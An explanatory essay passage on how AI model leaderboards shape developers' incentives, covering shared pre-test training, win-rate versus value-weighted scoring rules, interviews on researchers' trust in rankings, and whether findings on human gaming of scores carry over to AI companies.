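Chen and colleagues show that giving every model the same training before the test can remove the incentive to train further, because further training then adds very little. They tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which measures how well a model works out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, one model needed only 18 more training steps to overtake the next, but after 3,000 shared steps it would need 384,668.

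The second figure comes from fitted curves, so its exact value means little. The larger models in one family may differ more in quality than the best models from rival companies. Close rivals could then overtake one another with much less effort, and the organiser would need to give all of them more training.

Effort always improves the AI model in Raman and colleagues' game but never does in this one. The two-task model allows for both real work and gaming, but nobody has measured its quantities for AI companies, so researchers can't yet predict how much of each a real leaderboard produces.

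### Why an all-round model can win more votes

A ranking can also influence what kind of model a company builds. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study a new producer that divides a fixed total value among several tasks. Users choose a model separately for each task and are more likely, but not certain, to pick the better one. The producer tries to maximize its win rate, the average chance that users pick its model.

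Suppose there are two tasks and the existing model is worth 5 points on each. The developer of a new model has 12 points to divide between them. If the developer puts 6 into each task, users pick the new model 73% of the time. If the developer puts all 12 into one task, users nearly always pick the new model on that task and almost never on the other, so its overall win rate is about 50%.

The even split wins more often, but users do better with the specialist. The total value they receive from the two tasks rises from 10 to about 11.5 with the even split and to about 17 with the specialist. They can use the newcomer for one task and keep the old model for the other.

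A newcomer with only 8 to divide would win more often by specialising, because an even split would leave it behind on both tasks. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a strong enough newcomer gets the highest win rate by having the same chance of winning on every task.

Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying the chance of winning by the value of the answer. In the example, the specialist then scores about 12 and the even split about 8.8. A leaderboard could do this by asking voters to rate answers as well as choose between them, though they acknowledge that such ratings may be inaccurate.

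The two scoring rules produce less extreme differences when each task has a maximum value. Donahue and Raghavan tested this using existing models' performance data for 13 tasks, giving a newcomer a total of 120 to divide among them, with a maximum of 10 per task. The plan with the highest win rate put between 6 and 10 into every task, while the one with the highest weighted win rate put 10 into twelve tasks and nothing into the last.

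In this game, improving a model can leave users worse off. If one model is worth 5 and its rival improves from 1 to 4, users mistakenly pick the rival 27% of the time instead of 2%, so the average value they receive falls from about 4.93 to 4.73.

The argument for specialists applies to people who switch between models, but someone who uses one chatbot for everything may prefer the all-rounder. The total value in this game is also fixed, so a leaderboard can redirect effort but can't raise it.

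### Researchers who use rankings they distrust

A company has more reason to pursue a high rank if people act on it. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Seven said they relied mainly on recommendations from other people. Some used leaderboards to narrow the choice, and most tested models themselves before choosing one. Seven also knew that developers could train models for fixed benchmarks.

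Some researchers had to pay attention to rankings whether or not they trusted them. All three interviewees who worked on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, said reviewers expected comparisons with the best models. Interviewees from other fields reported no such pressure. Researchers may therefore include a highly ranked model in published work even when they doubt the ranking.

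Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them, though their own count of people who did both was six. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The interviewer showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression.

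The interviews probably understate the influence of rankings in one respect, because a colleague's recommendation may itself have come from a leaderboard. But they covered only eight people, recruited through one university department and personal contacts, so they don't show how the largest buyers of AI choose a model.

### Why the findings might carry over

The case for applying the earlier findings to AI developers depends on scoring rules rather than psychology. If an easy action earns as many points as a valuable one, people and companies that care about points have a reason to choose the easy one. Duolingo learners repeated old lessons, and AI developers trained models on questions like those in the benchmarks. A company may respond to this incentive more reliably than a learner, since it can test how each change affects its score and pay people to work on the changes that raise it.

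Some of the findings on effort may also apply to AI developers. Leaderboards seem to encourage strong Kaggle teams, and leading AI companies are much more like those teams than like pupils in a remedial maths class.

### Why they might not

The findings on effort depend heavily on what people would have done without a ranking. We can't use a 3.5% rise in students' daily steps to estimate the size of an AI company's research budget. Some motives also differ. Strong pupils may have worked less to avoid appearing on a list in front of their classmates, but a company that sells AI models has good reason to want customers to see it ranked first. Engineers may enjoy beating a rival laboratory, but managers and investors largely decide how much the company spends.

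The evidence on gaming applies better to AI developers, though it mainly shows the direction of the effect rather than its size. Duolingo learners could collect points for weeks without anyone checking what they had learned, whereas an AI company may lose customers if its high-scoring model does poor work. In the two-task model, if customers made real work ten times as valuable to a company, the company would have to put ten times as much weight on rank before it began gaming. But a high rank may also be worth far more to a company than to a language learner, and nobody has measured how its value to a company compares with that of real work.

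That balance probably varies from one use of AI to another. A company can more freely pursue a high score when users rarely discover mistakes, as with medical questions, than when they notice them quickly, as with code.
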